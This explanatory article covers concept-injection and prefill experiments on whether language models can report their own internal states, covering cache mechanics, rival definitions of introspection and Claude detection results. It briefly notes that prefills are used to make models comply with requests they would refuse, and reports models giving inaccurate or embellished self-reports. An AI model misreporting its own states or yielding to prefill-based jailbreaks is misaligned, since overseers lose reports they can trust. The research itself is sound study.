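# Can language models consult their own earlier states? Concept injection and prefill experiments

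## What a language model keeps from earlier in a conversation

Concept injection is a technique for studying language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity, then asks the model about its own state and checks whether its answers reflect the change. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, devised the technique in 2025 to test whether models can report on what happens inside them, and described the results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Other researchers have since repeated the experiments on openly available models and debated what they show.

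In one experiment, Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked it to name the word that the sentence brought to mind. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey wrote "bread" as its reply, which was an odd response to that sentence. When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it called the word an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity while it processed the sentence. This time the model said it had intended the word. The text of the two conversations was identical up to the model's final answer, so the text could not explain why that answer changed.

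Concluding that the model looked back at an earlier intention requires a further inference. Whether it could have done so depends on what information from just before the word appeared is still available to it when the question arrives.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The transcript is the text of the conversation so far, as the model receives it.

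The model holds a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers computed at each layer for each token the model's activations.

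A layer does two kinds of work. One part, a small neural network, treats every position separately. The other part, attention, is the only place where information passes from one position to another. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the steps. At each position the layer multiplies the residual stream (after rescaling it) by three fixed matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. In the informal gloss of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query represents the information wanted at a position, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value is the content it contributes. The layer then compares the query q at the current position with the key kⱼ at each position j up to and including the current one:

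weight of j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum in the denominator runs over all those positions, so the weights add up to one. The layer averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices.

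In attention, a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that a new token therefore leaves the activations of all earlier tokens unchanged. Instead of recomputing them, the serving software stores the keys and values of every past token at every layer in the key-value cache, or simply the cache. At each step, the model computes vectors only for the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

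A prior state is the set of activations that the model computed at an earlier token position. Later positions can reach it only through the cache. For example, at the position just before a reply begins, the residual stream ends up encoding a prediction of the reply's first word, spread over many candidates. The program picks one candidate, and only that one enters the transcript. The other candidates and their probabilities survive, if at all, only as traces in the keys and values stored at that position.

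Later positions have limited access to what the model computed at earlier ones, because each layer attends to keys and values from the same layer. Anything the model computes in layer 20 at one position is available to later positions only from layer 21 upwards. The last layer's output is used to predict the next token, and no keys or values are computed from it.

### Why the cache adds nothing to the transcript

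In ordinary use, the transcript and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) determine everything in the cache, so it is not a private memory. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, describes the cache as a function in which, for a given model, the entry at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. Zhang tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, by saving the cache for a document, loading it again and comparing the continuation with one produced from scratch. All 24 tokens matched, and the raw scores behind the next-token prediction differed by at most 0.02, about what hardware rounding would produce.

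Qasim and colleagues removed the cache altogether. On six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, they generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 while recomputing everything, and the two runs matched on every token. They note that some models have layers that attend only to a recent window of text. In those layers, rebuilding a token's key requires its position in the window as well as its residual vector. That position also follows from the transcript, so the argument still holds.

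The match requires the same model at the same numerical precision. When Zhang stored a cache with 8 bits per number instead of 16, the continuation agreed with the original for only 16 of 32 tokens. Rounding makes the cache less accurate but adds no information about the past.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the cache as an exact internal state that summarizes all previous inputs, so the cache and the next token together determine the next output. This is compatible with Zhang's description. The cache is all that the model carries forward from its earlier computation, and anyone with the transcript and the weights can rebuild it.

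A server can delete the cache to save memory. Gemma's cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token, and a conversation of 20 turns fills more than 100 megabytes. If the user comes back after that, the model processes the whole transcript again and computes the same keys and values.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* asked how adding something to a model's activations during an earlier turn could make a difference if the model re-reads the conversation from scratch for each reply. Another commenter answered that the injection acts on the re-reading. If a transcript contains the German word "Brot", the model probably computes the meaning "bread" at that word's position, and the computation at later positions uses that result. Altering the activations at that position whenever the model processes it can therefore have effects many tokens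 later. Lindsey uses "retroactively" in the sense that the injection, made during the re-reading, applies to an early part of the transcript.

Lindsey describes two ways a model might decide whether it had meant to say "bread". It might go back to the sentence and work out afresh what it would have said, or it might consult the prediction it had already computed at the position before the word and check whether "bread" fits. In an undisturbed conversation, both routes carry the same information, because the earlier prediction is itself a product of the earlier text. They differ only in which stored numbers the model uses and how much of the work it repeats, so a correct answer is not evidence for either one.

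To tell the routes apart, researchers have to change the activations without changing the text, so that the cache is no longer the one the text would have produced. If the answer then follows the altered activations, they must have contributed to it, though how much and in what role is less clear. Later positions can access the earlier words only through the cache, mostly from the lowest layers, where the vectors are still close to the bare tokens. Lindsey therefore treats the two routes as ends of a spectrum, with many intermediate representations that a model might be using.

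### Concept vectors and injection

To change the activations in a meaningful way, one needs a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. Lindsey's recipe is short. The model receives the request "Tell me about bread." and Lindsey records the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply would start. Lindsey does the same for 100 other words, from desks and jackets to rice and enigmas, and takes the mean. The mean captures what all such requests have in common, such as the fact that a user is asking for information. Subtracting it leaves the part specific to bread:

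v = a(bread) − mean of a(other words)

The result v is the concept vector. Lindsey's main experiments used 50 of these vectors, for words such as "dust", "poetry", "secrecy" and "bread".

Other methods also use subtraction. Lindsey made some vectors by contrasting just two prompts, such as a vector for "all caps" from a pair in which one prompt was in capital letters. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) compared many pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asked the model to talk about the concept, and the other asked it to talk about anything. They then extracted the main direction along which the pairs differed. To check the result, they added the vector for "cat" while the model wrote, and the model began to discuss cats unprompted.

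Injection is a single addition, carried out at a chosen layer and on a chosen set of tokens:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one of those tokens and α is the strength. A toy example with three numbers instead of thousands shows how the injection reaches a later token. Suppose the activations for "Tell me about bread." are (3, 1, 2) and the mean over the other words is (2, 2, 2). The concept vector is the difference, (1, −1, 0). Suppose also that two tokens of an unrelated sentence have residual streams (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Injecting the vector into the first token at strength 2 changes its residual stream to (3, 0, 0) and leaves the second unchanged.

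Suppose a later token attends to these two tokens with the query (1, 0, 0). We leave out the matrices and the scaling by √d, so each residual stream serves as its own key and value. Before the injection, both tokens score 1, so each gets half the weight and the later token receives their average, (1, 1, 1.5). After the injection, the scores are 3 and 1, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the later token receives roughly (2.76, 0, 0.36). The injection has shifted the later token's input along the bread direction without changing the transcript or directly modifying the later token.

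This is possible because, as Qasim and colleagues state, the residual vectors of all positions at any given layer determine what the model predicts next, regardless of how those vectors came about. The layers above an injection process the sum h + αv like any other vector, with no separate record of which part was added. Below the injected layer, the keys and values are still those computed from the text. The cache can therefore hold an intact record of the words alongside an altered record of how the model interpreted them.

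The procedure leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the model behaves as before once the researcher stops adding the vector. Ben Brubaker's comparison of the procedure to neurosurgery, in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), is misleading in that respect.

Experimenters choose the layer, the strength and the tokens for an injection, and their choices vary considerably. In the bread case, Lindsey injected only on the tokens of the sentence and tried strengths from 1 to 16. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used strengths from 3.5 to 6 on one large open model and from 3 to 11 on another. In most of their experiments, they kept injecting while the model wrote its answer. The length of v differs between models and recipes, so equal values of α need not mean equally strong interventions.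 Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected only while the model built the cache for an opening exchange, and removed the vector before asking about it.

The choice of which tokens receive the injection matters most for questions about the past. If the injection continues into the answer, the model may be responding to an ongoing disturbance. If it stops before the answer, as in the bread case, the concept can affect the answer only through the cache, so the experiment provides evidence about an earlier state.

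Lindsey acknowledges that concept vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one. The method introduces one such meaning because it records the vector when the model is about to talk about the word. The vector for "bread" may therefore represent something closer to "I am about to talk about bread" than to bread itself. Lindsey remarks that this makes the trick more likely to work in a test of whether a model meant to say a word. But it also makes the vector a less neutral probe in experiments that test only what the model is thinking about.

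### Turns, prefills and post-training

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Normally the program running the model fills the assistant's turn with tokens picked from the model's predictions. But whoever assembles the sequence can also write text into the assistant's turn, and the model will process that text as if it had produced it. Text inserted this way is called a prefill.

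Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguish prefills by where the text is inserted. In one example, they insert an argument for blockbusters into the turn of a model that reliably chooses indie games over blockbusters. The argument can be part of the reasoning before the answer, or it can be the first 25 words or so of the answer, cut off mid-sentence so that the model has to continue it. It can also be a complete earlier reply, followed by a new message from the user. Lindsey's "bread" is of this last kind, a complete past turn of one word. People use prefills to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, and safety researchers use them to see how a model continues after a bad start. Engineers who run models on servers also use "prefill" for an unrelated step, filling the cache from the incoming text.

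The transcript determines the cache, so a prefilled "bread" leaves the same keys and values as a "bread" that the program picked from the model's own predictions, and nothing in the cache records who supplied the word. In both cases the model computes a prediction at the position before the word, but with a prefill the program ignores it. When a model correctly calls a prefilled word an accident, it can only be relying on how well the word fits what came before, whether it judges that from the sentence or from its earlier prediction.

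How a model responds to a poor fit depends partly on its training. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a predictor that will continue any document. Further training, called post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner. Anthropic trains Claude models to write one side of a dialogue, as a character called the Assistant, and to resist prefills that would make this character behave differently. Lindsey credits that training with making the Assistant reasonably good at recognizing out-of-character lines and steering away from them. To separate what a model can do from how its character has learned to respond, Lindsey also ran the experiments on unreleased variants that share a pretrained network with the public Claude models but had different post-training, meant to stop them from refusing requests.

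## What counts as a report on an internal state

When a model calls a prefilled word an accident, it makes a statement about itself that may well be true. Whether it is also a report on an internal state depends on how the model arrived at it. Researchers usually discuss this as a question about introspection, and they disagree about which ways of getting from an internal state to a statement count as introspection.

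Lindsey's definition has four parts. A model demonstrates introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets all of these criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true. Models often fail here, for example by claiming knowledge they lack.
2. Grounding: the description causally depends on what it describes, so a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, only because its developers trained it to. It has not inspected its architecture.
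3. Internality: the causal influence stays inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written. A model may notice that a user has jailbroken it, meaning tricked it into breaking its rules, because its earlier answers look odd. Anyone reading those answers could infer the same thing.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the fact about its own state internally, before or while it writes the description.

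A thought experiment motivates the last criterion. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and, while it answers, stimulates neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as the question naturally prompts, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and the influence ran inside the model. But nothing in the model had recognized the thought before the word came out. Lindsey therefore requires a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another of the model's internal states. Here it would be something like "a thought about love".

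Concept injection tests the first three criteria directly. The experimenter knows which concept was injected and can check the model's answer against it. Comparing trials with and without the injection shows whether the answer depends on it. When the task was to detect an injection, Lindsey counted a success only if the model's report of noticing something came before its first mention of the injected word, because after that mention the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In the bread experiment, the transcripts match, so the model could not have inferred the injection from the text. Accuracy is harder to judge there, since it is unclear what internal state would make "I meant to say it" true.

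Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and calls this an important limitation. The method is to ask a question that the injected concept cannot answer by itself. A model injected with "love" can answer "What are you thinking about?" just by producing the word, but the word does not answer whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts. Lindsey argues that a model that answers "yes" to this second question with the injection and "no" without it must have registered the thought in some way, or at least some property of it, such as that it did not fit the context. The argument assumes that the injection does not simply make "yes" more likely.

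### Four other definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition. They call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. These conditions are close to Lindsey's first two criteria. They call the definition lightweight because it does not require direct or special access.

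Comșa and Shanahan applied their definition to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, a model that had written a short poem about elephants described its creative process in six steps, which included reading the poem aloud several times, something it had no way of doing. They conclude that the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work, so it lacks the causal link that the definition requires.

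The second report concerned sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token from the model's predictions. The model does not receive this setting as input. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, and the model's reasoning about the sentence led to its report.

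Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but reading a thermometer is not introspection. Asking the model also has no practical benefit if an outside evaluator can learn just as much from the same sentence.

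Under their own definition, introspection is any process that yields information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any process that requires no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Introspection in this sense can still make mistakes.

Song and colleagues also tested the temperature reports. Four models wrote "factual", "crazy" or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. They nearly always reported a "HIGH" temperature after a crazy sentence and a "LOW" one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than other models did, and none did better than guessing. Many such reports are therefore wrong and fail even the lightweight definition, so the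 definitions disagree only about the accurate ones.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone. The paper tests for this by comparing two models. Model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if it reports F correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails this test, because the sentence is likely to appear in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" may pass, but not if another model could infer it from a lot of negative feedback on such problems in the training data.

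Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it after training on the same facts about Llama. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points to two weaknesses in this evidence. The models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, and the comparison did not control for how similar the two models' internal predictions were. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, which could explain why it predicts itself best.

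Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as one mechanism, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then works out the property in question. A model that decides whether it meant to say "bread" by recomputing what it would have said is using the same kind of process. A model could therefore pass their test in this way without consulting any earlier state. Lindsey prefers to call such abilities self-modeling or self-knowledge and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

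The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, wanted a definition of introspection that could also cover animals and aliens. For them, a system introspects when one of its processes represents its current mental states and makes that information available for controlling its ongoing behavior. The system must represent an actual mental state, but need not represent it as one. The definition includes inferring your own anger from your raised voice, as you might infer someone else's. "Current" states include persisting states that are not active, such as long-term memories. A prediction from an earlier token position would count as current only if its traces in the cache make it a persisting state of that kind.

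Stoljar replies in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection* that this is too general to define a field of study. As a parody, Stoljar coins "bistrospection" for the process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behavior. Such processes exist, but they have too little in common to be worth studying together. Stoljar proposes requiring that the states be conscious and that the process differ from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people's conscious states.

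The first restriction would make every verdict on a language model depend on whether it has conscious states, which Lindsey's experiments do not address. The second would exclude a model that infers its state from its own text. Kammerer and Frankish expect some readers to want a richer notion of introspection, and answer that it could build in assumptions drawn from the human case. They add that anyone who reserves the word for the traditional notion can still contribute by treating the project as a study of some other interesting form of mental self-representation.

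### Five hard cases

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, take a stricter view that requires both privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input provides, and a second-order representation. They illustrate the difference with a simple alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations exceeds a threshold.

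The table applies six definitions to this alarm and to the other cases above, assuming that each report is accurate. Some verdicts come from the works themselves, and the rest from applying their wording.

| Case | Comșa and Shanahan | Binder and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Kammerer and Frankish | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is a transformer because of its training | no | no | no | no | no | no |
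| Guesses its temperature from its own text | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Notices manipulation by rereading its answers | yes, within one response | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Says "love" because of an internal push | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no | no |
| Alarm that prints "altered" | yes | yes | yes, unless amended | unclear | unclear | no |

Binder and colleagues' definition classifies the cases differently because M2 receives the same question as M1. If the question follows a strange conversation, M2 also receives the strange answers and can draw the same conclusion from them. But if M1 writes the elephant sentence as part of its answer, M2 never receives that sentence. Lindsey's complaint that the definition allows inferences from a model's own outputs therefore applies to the temperature case.

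Kammerer and Frankish allow a report to count even if the system infers its state from its own behavior. The temperature guess fails because a setting in the sampling program is hardly a mental state. An obsession with some topic, which a model might notice after a few sentences, is a better candidate. In the "love" case, it is unclear whether anything represents the state apart from the sentence itself. The alarm's simplicity would not disqualify it, since Kammerer and Frankish give a mercury thermometer as an example of a direct representational system. But an alarm that only prints a message would not qualify, because it has to supply information that the model could use to control its behavior.

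Comșa and Shanahan limit their definition because a report about an earlier turn may mix up several entities. Any language model can take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had been the speaker all along. They therefore asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response. Taken strictly, this limit casts doubt on every answer to "Did you mean to say that?", because the question always comes a turn later. The concern is weaker when the same model processes the whole conversation, since its cache for the earlier turn then stays the same.

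Song and colleagues anticipated a case like the alarm: a model with an efficient shortcut to the value of one neuron would not intuitively be introspecting, because that state is too "low level". They suggest that one could amend the definition to exclude such states, but they do not say how low level a state must be to be excluded.

### Privileged access

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain privileged access with the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behavior, while other people have to rely on your expression, your words or a physiological measurement. For language models, they propose a strict version, which requires that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover a quantity, and that the model can access that quantity because its internal states encode it.

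Whether a model has this kind of access therefore depends on the observer it is compared with. In ordinary use, anyone with the transcript and the weights can rebuild the cache, so the model has no state that is private from someone who has a copy of it. It can still have an advantage over someone who sees only the text. It can also have an advantage in the sense of Song and colleagues, if an outsider would need a computationally demanding analysis of the activations to learn what the model can report with little computation.

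Whether a report counts as a report on an internal state can depend on the choice of observer. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. For each person, the experimenters drew random weights for five attributes of a product, such as a refrigerator. The weights never appeared in training. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. An observer confined to one conversation could not have known the weights, but one who could sample many of the model's choices could have estimated them, as the experimenters did.

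Even a label derived from a model's activations may not be private. Li Ji-An and colleagues fitted a direction in activation space to short descriptions of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions, and used each sentence's position along it as a label. They showed a model labeled examples, asked it to label new sentences, and took its success as a sign that it was monitoring its own activations. But a model could get the labels right just by judging the morality of the sentences. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction, and accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

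Singh and colleagues also used labels based on the main directions along which the activations varied. They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of the input tokens, before any layer had processed them, and it predicted these labels as well as the model did or better. Success at this task is therefore not evidence of privileged access, although other versions of the task might still require such access.

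Aoki and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments on whether models can control their activations, and designed a test that avoids it. They had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave it a score each time, calculated from its activations by a rule they did not reveal. The model had to raise the score, and because the sentence never changed, it could not do so by writing different text. Across four open models and three datasets, the effects were small and inconsistent.

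Concept injection meets the requirement by design, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The injected concept does not appear in the input, so someone reading the text cannot tell which trials include an injection.

### Why privileged access may not be enough

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They point out that a language model performs all its computation on internal states. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it uses its own activations, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of the review. Such a representation is first-order, meaning that it concerns the task. A task defined in terms of activations does not by itself require introspection either, since the model may solve it by the same kind of computation. A state may also vary reliably with a first-order representation without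 being about it.

Singh and colleagues explain what is missing by comparison with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. Any program can use the values in its memory, for example by adding two stored numbers. A program with reflection can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as which variables it currently holds and what type each one has, and choose its next step accordingly. The researchers ask whether transformers, which always use their activations, also represent descriptions of those activations that they can act on.

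Accurate reports cannot show whether a system really monitors its own states, because the alarm could produce the same reports as a system that does. If injections usually make the activations larger, the alarm will detect them reliably through a direct causal path inside the system, even though it contains only a threshold and a message. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), a reply to Kammerer and Frankish, raises the same problem for introspection in general and calls for measures that can isolate it from first-order processes and response biases.

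Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for a second-order representation. A signal that supposedly means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to express less confidence. And experiments should be able to separate the signal's meaning from the cue that triggers it. For the alarm, this would mean testing large activations without an injection, and injections that don't change the size of the activations. In their experiment with misleading prompts, models often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them toward a concept.

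They admit that none of this is a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. The standard is also stricter than some theories of human self-knowledge, according to which people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they apply to others.

Lindsey claims only "functional introspective awareness", says that the underlying mechanisms could be shallow and narrowly specialized, and warns that the ability may not have the philosophical significance it has in humans. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticize define their targets functionally, but object that a term like "introspective awareness" encourages readers to infer more than the results support.

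The reply works for accuracy, grounding and internality, which concern whether a description is true and what it depends on. It works less well for Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, which concerns what happens inside the model before it gives the description. The indirect evidence for this is a pattern of "yes" answers with an injection and "no" answers without one, but the alarm could produce that pattern too. One could say that the alarm has registered a property of the model's state, that the activations are unusually large, and Lindsey allows the recognition to be that partial. But then the fourth criterion excludes little beyond cases like "love", and the dispute with Singh and colleagues is about whether such a simple signal should be called a representation.

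A model could draw on an earlier state without meeting the stricter standard. For example, a circuit might compare the model's stored prediction with the word that followed, and make "that was an accident" more likely when the two differ. The model's answer would then depend on an earlier state through an internal path, even if nothing in the model represented that prediction as its own intention.

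## Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey's best-known experiment is more direct than the bread experiment, in which the model isn't told that its activations may have been altered. In it, Lindsey explains concept injection to the model, asks whether it detects an injected thought, and counts how often it says yes and then names the right concept.

In the first turn of a short conversation, the user explains the experiment. The user claims to be an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and to be able to inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. Half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word, and the other half will be controls. The next turn is a prewritten assistant reply, "Ok." The user then starts the first trial by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if it does, what that thought concerns.

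The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues through the question and every token of the answer, so the model processes the explanation before the injection begins. Because the injection is still active while the model answers, this experiment, unlike those by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, cannot show whether a model used an earlier state.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with the same 50 concept vectors as in the other main experiments. For each model, Lindsey tried evenly spaced layers from bottom to top and injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, running 50 trials with randomly chosen words for each combination of layer and strength. Lindsey always injected a vector at the layer it came from, so injection at a layer might work well because that layer represents concepts clearly or because the layers above it can use the change.

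### What counts as a success

A response had to meet four conditions:

1. The model answers yes, claiming to notice an injected thought.
2. It names the injected concept or something closely related.
3. It claims to notice the thought before it mentions the word.
4. The answer is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the responses. Under its instructions for the third condition, an answer failed if its first word was the injected word, or if the tested model denied noticing anything, started talking about the word and then reversed its denial.

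The third condition enforces Lindsey's criterion of internality. Suppose the concept is "dust" and the answer begins "I notice something unusual". The transcript so far contains an explanation of the experiment, a question and those four words, none of which relate to dust. A control trial presents the same text up to the start of the answer, so a reader could not tell whether this was an injection trial. If the model claims to notice something on injection trials and not on controls, the difference must come from its activations. That argument no longer works once the word "dust" has appeared.

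Lindsey told VentureBeat he found it striking that the model "has this one step of meta". The order of the words is good evidence that the cause was internal, but it doesn't show that the model recognized anything. An injection might simply make the model more likely to say "yes", which Lindsey checked for by asking unrelated questions.

The judge's instructions were also a little more lenient than the third condition suggests. They allowed the model to claim a thought "along with" the word, and they listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word as an acceptable answer. That answer is close to the "love" case, in which a model begins a natural sentence and the injection supplies its last word. Most of the successful answers that Lindsey prints look stronger. With "dust", for example, the model mentioned something unusual before it mentioned a sense of dust that felt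 "artificially prominent".

### Results for the Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at its best setting, a strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. A strength of 4 worked about equally well. On 100 control trials, the model never claimed to detect anything, and neither did any of the other public Claude models.

Both numbers come from small samples. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is about ten successes, and Lindsey picked the best setting after trying many, which tends to inflate the result somewhat. Zero false positives in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and zero.

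The two rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Take a simplified model that says yes on 20% of injection trials and never on controls, with half of all trials containing an injection. A "yes" from this model settles the matter. After a "no", the probability that there was an injection is

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The "no" lowers the probability that a concept was injected only from 50% to 44%. Someone using such answers to check whether a model was in an unusual state would learn almost nothing from a denial.

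Opus 4.1's success at noticing injected concepts peaked sharply at one layer. Injections above that layer sometimes led the model to mention the concept without recognizing it as an injected thought. In a separate comparison of famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, the model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it had some success in every category.

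Lindsey also injected random vectors, which stand for no concept. The model did not react to them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it claimed to notice something in only 9 of 100 trials. Since a random vector has no correct name, these nine answers cannot have met the second condition, so the comparison with 20% favors random vectors. A concept vector with its sign flipped worked about as well as the original at strength 4. For both random and flipped vectors, the words the model named, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but points out that it may still have been right that something was there.

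Opus 4 performed about as well as Opus 4.1, and the other public models did worse. Among those, more capable models were not clearly better. To account for how readily each model says yes, Lindsey subtracted the rate of false positives from the rate of successes. This matters most for the unreleased variants with different post-training, some of which often claimed to detect thoughts on control trials. In its false positives, the Opus 4 variant most often named "apple" or "elephant". But the variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly more successes than false positives. Models with only pretraining gave many false positives, and none scored above zero after the subtraction, which suggests that post-training plays a large part in the ability.

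### How attempts fail

Four out of five injections into Opus 4.1 did not lead to a successful detection, even at the best setting. In the plainest kind of failure, typical at low strengths, the model responds that it detects nothing and that its processing feels normal. The signal may be too weak to detect in these cases. But the model also missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, and Lindsey counts those misses as more genuine failures.

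Sometimes the model denies detecting an injected thought, but the concept still appears in its answer. With "ocean", it wrote that it did not detect an injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector was clearly strong enough to change what the model wrote, which shows that a concept can influence an answer without becoming available for a report. Lindsey leaves open the possibility that the model registered the thought internally but something else, such as a trained habit of refusing, kept it from reporting the thought.

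At high strengths, the concept dominates the model's response. The model may treat the concept as something in its surroundings. For example, "dust" produced the remark "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust". It may also lose track of who is speaking, as when "vegetables" led it to write "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Or it may ignore the question, and at still higher strengths it often writes garbled text. Lindsey calls this "brain damage". The experiment can therefore work only within a limited range of strengths, and that range varies by concept.

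In some answers, mostly after injections in the higher layers, the model recognizes the concept only after writing the word. Given the vector for "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything and began to describe its state, writing "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters". It broke off, remarked that this was odd, and then correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The report is accurate and the injection caused it, but the third condition keeps it from counting as a success because the model by then had the same evidence as anyone reading the answer.

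Even a successful answer can contain much that nobody can check. With the "constellations" vector injected, Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. With vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", it claimed emotional reactions. The experiment supports the model's claim that something was injected and its naming of the concept. The rest may be embellishment, probably encouraged by a prompt that talks about thoughts and minds. In the "poetry" trial, the model suggested that it might not be detecting an injection and might only have become more sensitive because it expected one.

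### Changing the question

The ability would be less interesting if it depended on the exact wording of the prompt, so Lindsey tried a few alternatives on Opus 4.1. Injecting a concept makes the model more likely to talk about it, and in the original prompt the easiest way to do so is to claim to have detected it. In one alternative, Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it mention the injected concept without claiming detection. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, about as often as before.

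Leaving out the explanation made a much larger difference. When Lindsey just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. But only two of the 50 answers had any recognizable connection with the concept. In one, the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing" after an injection of "amphitheaters". The model does much better when the prompt explains what to look for, so results obtained with that explanation are weak evidence of what it would report unprompted.

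Lindsey's other questions, such as "What are you thinking about?", are easier to answer correctly. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. Lindsey concedes that an impulse to say the word would be enough to produce a correct answer.

### Larger open models

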